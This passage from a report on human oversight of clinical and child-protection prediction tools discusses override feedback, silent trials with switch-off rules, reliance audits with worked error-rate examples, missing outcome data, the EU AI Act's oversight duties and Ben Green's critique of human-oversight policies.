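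The pharmacist trial is the best evidence for involving someone besides the doctor, but it tested the message to the pharmacist and the warning in the record together, so either may have caused the improvement. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a study by Boussina and colleagues in which in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after an emergency department introduced alerts for nurses. The study compared deaths before and after the change, so it can't rule out other causes, and it didn't compare sending alerts to nurses with sending them to doctors.

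A remote reviewer sees only the record, which may be the same information the tool used. She can spot a duplicated report or a faulty reading but not a patient's grey face or a frightened child. She also adds a delay, which matters more in sepsis than in a review of old case files. A service might therefore let reviewers dismiss alerts only for listed, well-understood errors and send all other alerts straight to frontline staff.

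### Telling staff how overridden cases turned out

People can't learn from overriding alerts if they never hear what happened next. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would convince them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some mentioned evidence from clinical trials, and others mentioned the experience of dismissing an alert and later seeing the patient diagnosed with sepsis.

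That experience is persuasive but a biased sample. If 14 percent of a tool's alerts are true and a worker overrides 100 of them at random, she will be wrong 14 times and right 86 times. Hospitals and child-protection agencies tend to review cases that end badly, so she may hear about the 14 but not the 86. She would then learn to follow every alert. Fair feedback has to include the alerts she was right to override and those she followed needlessly.

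Feedback of this kind takes staff time, and workers will dread it if managers use it to assign blame. It is easier to provide in a hospital, where a diagnosis may take days, than in child protection.

### A trial period with a rule for switching the tool off

A service can run a tool silently before staff see any alerts, and compare its output with what happens to patients or families. Wong and colleagues say that testing both Epic models silently at the same time would have been ideal, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial is therefore much easier before a tool goes live.

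The service should decide in advance what results would make it stop using the tool. For example, it might switch the tool off unless at least 10 percent of alerts are true and at least 3 percent identify a case that staff had not already found. In Michigan, the first version of Epic's model would have passed the first test but narrowly failed the second, with 183 useful alerts among 6,971 patients.

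Small trials can be misleading. If 14 of the first 100 alerts are true, the real share could plausibly be from about 8 to 22 percent. With 56 true alerts in 400, the range narrows to about 11 to 18 percent. A trial also delays any benefit, and a fixed rule may lead a service to abandon a tool that engineers could have repaired.

Without such a rule, a weak tool can stay in use for years. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of Epic's first sepsis model gave results ranging from worse than chance to strong. More than 100 organisations kept that model after a better version was available. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 evaluation, told the University of Michigan that hospitals need more open models that outsiders can easily test and hospitals can turn off if they prove useless.

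### How to audit reliance

To learn whether staff rely on alerts appropriately, a service has to examine both the alerts they followed and the ones they overrode. Suppose staff followed 400 of the invented tool's 1,140 alerts and overrode the other 740. The service draws 100 at random from each group and asks experienced reviewers, who don't know what staff decided, to establish whether each alert was true.

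| | Alerts in the year | True in a sample of 100 | Estimated true alerts | Estimated false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 400 | 30 | 120 | 280 |
| Overridden | 740 | 5 | 37 | 703 |

Staff therefore overrode about 24 percent of the true alerts (37 of 157) and followed about 28 percent of the false ones (280 of 983). The service should report both rates, because it can bring either one down to zero by telling staff to follow every alert or none. It also has to scale each sample up to the size of its group. Without scaling, the 200 sampled alerts would put the override rate for true alerts at only 14 percent (5 of 35).

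Five true alerts in a sample of 100 are too few for a precise estimate. Staff could plausibly have overridden anywhere from about 15 to 80 true alerts. Overriding a true alert is usually the most serious kind of mistake, so the service should put more of its effort into the overridden group.

An audit of alerts also can't find cases the tool failed to flag. In the invented example, the tool missed 40 true cases among the 8,860 without an alert, so a random check of 200 of those would probably find one or none. Reviewing serious incidents to see whether the tool had failed to flag them takes less work, but it can't produce a reliable rate of missed cases.

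### Why the outcome is missing when nobody looks

The audit depends on knowing whether an overridden alert was true, which is often unknown. Suppose a hotline closes 100 reports with high scores, and ten of the children are in danger. If no investigator visits and no later report arrives, the agency's records will contain no sign of harm to those ten, and all 100 overrides will appear correct.

Hospitals have the same problem in a less obvious form. Wong and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, she would count as not having it, and an alert about her would count as false. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who has no infection, which can make a false alert look correct. Wong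 and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced.

A service can partly check whether professionals were right to override a tool by using records that don't depend on its own decisions, such as the hospital visits Grimon and Mills used. It can also ask experts to review the full file, though they can't find an injury that nobody recorded. The most reliable method is to investigate a small random share of the overridden cases. In a hospital that may mean one more blood test, but in child protection it means sending an investigator to a family that a professional had decided not to investigate, so an agency would need strong grounds and probably outside approval.

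### Legal duties and Green's objection

The European Union's AI Act will soon require some of these conditions for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in public benefits, policing, courts and emergency triage. Suppliers must give the organisations that use these systems instructions that cover each system's accuracy, its known limitations and how to interpret its output. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand those limitations, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

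These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), objects to such rules. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He thinks the rules then do harm because they make a faulty tool look safe and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to frontline staff. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review before they adopt the tool.

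Much of the evidence supports Green. Explanations did not reliably help clinicians reject a biased model's diagnoses, and Polish clerks who were allowed to change a profile often lacked the time or encouragement to do so. But his claim about people's abilities is too broad if it means that oversight always fails. Allegheny County's staff could look up families' records themselves, and they did not follow many of the scores that a software fault had made too low.

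Oversight depends on working conditions, and the AI Act reflects this by requiring training, authority and support. But even if a supplier provides a stop button and an agency trains someone to press it, neither may know whether that person would press it at the right time. An agency could gather some of the evidence Green asks for by running an audit during a trial period, before it depends on the tool, and reporting both error rates.
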